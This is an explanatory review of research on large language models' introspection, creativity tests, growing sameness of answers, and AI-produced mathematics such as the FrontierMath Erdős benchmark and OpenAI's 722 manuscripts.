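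A later study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), found no such advantage. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues had not trained their models to predict their own behavior, so the ability may require training.

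Researchers can also plant an internal state in a model and test whether the model notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because the added pattern makes the model more likely to mention it anyway. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it, which is stronger evidence that it noticed.

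Anthropic reports that it did so in about 20% of trials with the best settings. Other models did so less often. The researchers warn that the question may prompt the models to invent some of the details they add, such as describing a thought as unusually intense.

Trials without an injection are essential, because a model that always reported one would otherwise get a perfect score. In the follow-up study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt states that half the trials have no injection, and noticing an injection is scored separately from identifying it. If a model reports an injection in 20% of the trials that have one and 2% of those that don't, it is detecting something, but it still misses four out of five injections. Opus 4.1's lead over the other models is weak evidence that the ability grows with general capability. No comparable rates are known for the leading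 models of late 2026, so it isn't possible to say whether the ability has grown since.

The flat self-prediction results in the GPT and Llama families have not been overturned, but they date from 2025 and cover only models working without extended reasoning. The evidence for a flat period is stronger for the hallucination rate, at Google between the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemini 3 Pro, and at OpenAI from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google's rate had fallen sharply by November 2026, while accuracy without search rose throughout.

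## Creativity and new ideas

Psychologists usually call an idea creative only if it is both new and useful. The most direct report that LLM creativity has stalled is *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), by Haase, Hanel and Pokutta. They gave 14 models two psychological tests in February and March 2025 and found no evidence that LLMs had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months.

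### Unrelated words and unusual uses

One test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. Software represents each noun as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. The score is

100 × the average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of nouns,

where θ is the angle between two lists. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so the angle between them is small, while "cat" and "thermostat" are much further apart. Each model took the test 100 times, and Haase and colleagues compared the scores with those of 8,907 people.

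The Alternative Uses Task is to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork or a tyre. Another language model, trained on human ratings, scored the originality of answers from the models and from 151 people. The table gives the average percentile (the share of people outscored) for half of the models.

| Model | Unrelated words | Unusual uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 |
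| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 23 | 72 |

All 14 models beat the average person at finding uses, but only seven did at naming unrelated words. If both tests measured the same ability, models that did well on one should do well on the other, but the correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.48. With so few models, the true figure is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be strongly positive.

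A single run is weak evidence of a model's ability. GPT-4.5 beat the average person at naming unrelated words in 94 of its 100 runs. Across all the models, scores on individual runs ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th.

### How solid is the standstill?

Haase and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results with scores that earlier experiments had reported for GPT-4, and did not run any 2023 models themselves. On the test of naming unrelated words, GPT-4 averaged the 83rd percentile in 2023, and GPT-4o averaged the 43rd. Part of that drop could come from differences between the experiments, since just naming the test in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 49th percentile to the 78th.

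The average originality of unusual uses for five objects rose from 3.22 to 3.67 on a five-point scale. Haase and colleagues report no significant difference because the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.02 to +0.92, so the data fit a rise of 0.9 about as well as they fit no rise.

The study also contains a fairer comparison, between two OpenAI models tested in the same week with the same prompts. The newer one, GPT-4.5, scored 32 percentile points higher than GPT-4o on the unrelated-words test and 8 points lower on the unusual-uses test. Whether OpenAI's models had become more creative depends on which test is used.

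Another widely quoted figure is that only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the top 10% of human scores for unusual uses. The counts for each model (always 56 or 112) suggest that a "response" here is a whole list of uses, scored by its average. Averaging hides rare good ideas. For example, a list with 95 ideas that score 3.5 and five that score 5 averages only 3.575. The figure is therefore weak evidence that models seldom have an excellent idea.

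Both tests also cover only a small part of creativity. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such tests had an average correlation of 0.27 with other measures of creativity, so they account for about 7% of the variation in those measures. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) points out that naming unrelated words doesn't require the answers to fit any purpose. A program could get a very high score by searching a dictionary for the ten most distant nouns, without coming up with any ideas. The uses test has been popular for decades, so models may have seen many good answers in training.

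The only three of the 14 models that reason before they answer were o3-mini and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. Later work includes stronger reasoning models and suggests improvement. In *CREATE* (2026), which tests how well models link distant concepts, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5, although GPT-5 ran at a lower reasoning effort. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) also cites earlier research in which LLMs' scores on such tests rose over time. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 study with old and new models under identical conditions, although it would be cheap to run.

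### Better answers, less variety

Suppose a model is equally likely to suggest either of two uses for a brick, which people rate 4.0 and 3.9. Training that rewards highly rated answers could lead it to give the first one every time. The average rating would rise from 3.95 to 4.0, but everyone who asked would get the same idea. Tests that score each answer separately can't detect this loss of variety.

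Models from different developers may also be giving more similar answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares answers from 68 models released over three years, using the same kind of distance as the unrelated-words test. On the unusual-uses task, which specifically asks for unexpected ideas, the average distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of open-ended requests, it fell only about an eighth as fast.

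*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case that LLMs all give much the same answers. For example, when models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to fall into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They sorted the answers by what each compared time to, and the answers did not fall into two groups.

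Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Much of the measured sameness came from this choice of baseline, though some remained after they corrected for it. Asking for more variety in the prompt reliably produced more, so users can reduce at least some of the sameness. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

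### Sixty-eight open problems

In mathematics, a computer can check whether an idea works, but someone still has to establish that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers.

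Bloom later helped build a stricter test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

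A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's two successes against Sol's zero are unlikely to be luck. The score alone could easily be, because if the two models were equally able and solved two problems between them, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI, which published the benchmark, had Astra try those two problems again, sometimes with different settings, and it succeeded in all ten attempts, each for less than $300. The other four models had failed at both problems. Astra's result is therefore real progress on a test where the earlier models scored zero.

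With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more problems, one of which dates back to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} qualify, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be as such sets grow. If each number is double the last, starting from 1, the largest of *n* numbers is half of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small.

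A model that scores zero on this benchmark may still have useful ideas, because it can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

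### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

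A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By late November, mathematicians had still not checked most of the collection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

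The way the texts are written makes them slower to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a different mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code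 solves the problem, but by a different proof.

OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the size of the collection is a poor measure of the model's ability. The overlap with Bloom's list is better evidence, because he picked his 68 problems before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many by OpenAI's release. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and on any budget, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's two. Still, a quarter of these hard, long-open problems were solved within about two months.

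### Discoveries outside mathematics

A model's contribution is harder to judge in biology because biology has no equivalent of Lean. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a group of biologists might reply that they had already studied the enzyme for years and had given the model their unpublished findings.

In that case, people would have done much of the work before the model was involved, though the model might still have added something. Researchers could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model only the literature published before the group's work and seeing whether it proposed the same enzyme. Without such a test, the discovery would be weak evidence that LLMs can have new scientific ideas by themselves.

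### New results or new concepts

The LessWrong commenter's criterion for mathematics was forming new concepts. A sceptic can accept every proof in Lean and still say that LLMs have made no progress on this, because a solution to an open problem may combine known methods in an order nobody had tried.

There is some evidence for this objection. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, and Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may take a long time to recognise a significant new one. Astra solved the 1931 problem by building a sequence of matrices, but when Bloom tried to understand the proof, he found it more natural to recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular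 grids of points.

But the same objection would apply to much of human mathematics. Mathematicians have sometimes solved famous problems by making a small change to a known method, and nobody says they lacked creativity. To show that LLMs are worse than humans at forming concepts, a sceptic would have to compare LLM and human proofs on similar problems.

Research also involves finding good questions, which these benchmarks don't test. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right intermediate statement than to prove it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions answered in the 722 manuscripts, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can at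 least find questions that experts consider surprising.

Writing a new definition is too easy to count as forming a concept. A short program could print thousands by combining properties from a list, and a few might be useful. A better sign is that a concept helps with problems other than the one that led to it. Researchers could collect the new definitions in AI-written proofs and in human proofs of comparable problems, hide where each came from, and count how many later papers use them on other problems. Nobody is known to have done this, and most of the AI proofs are only a few months old. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its unit-distance result has already inspired further work, but that work may reuse a technique from the proof rather than a new concept.

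Removing angular momentum from a model's training data would give an answer sooner, but the experiment is hard to design. Physicists worked with angular momentum long before they had the cross product, the operation textbooks now use to define it. Leaving the cross product in would give the model a large hint, but removing it along with everything else that grew out of angular momentum might take away tools the model needs for other physics. The experimenters would also have to train a large model from scratch, and nobody is known to have done so for this purpose.
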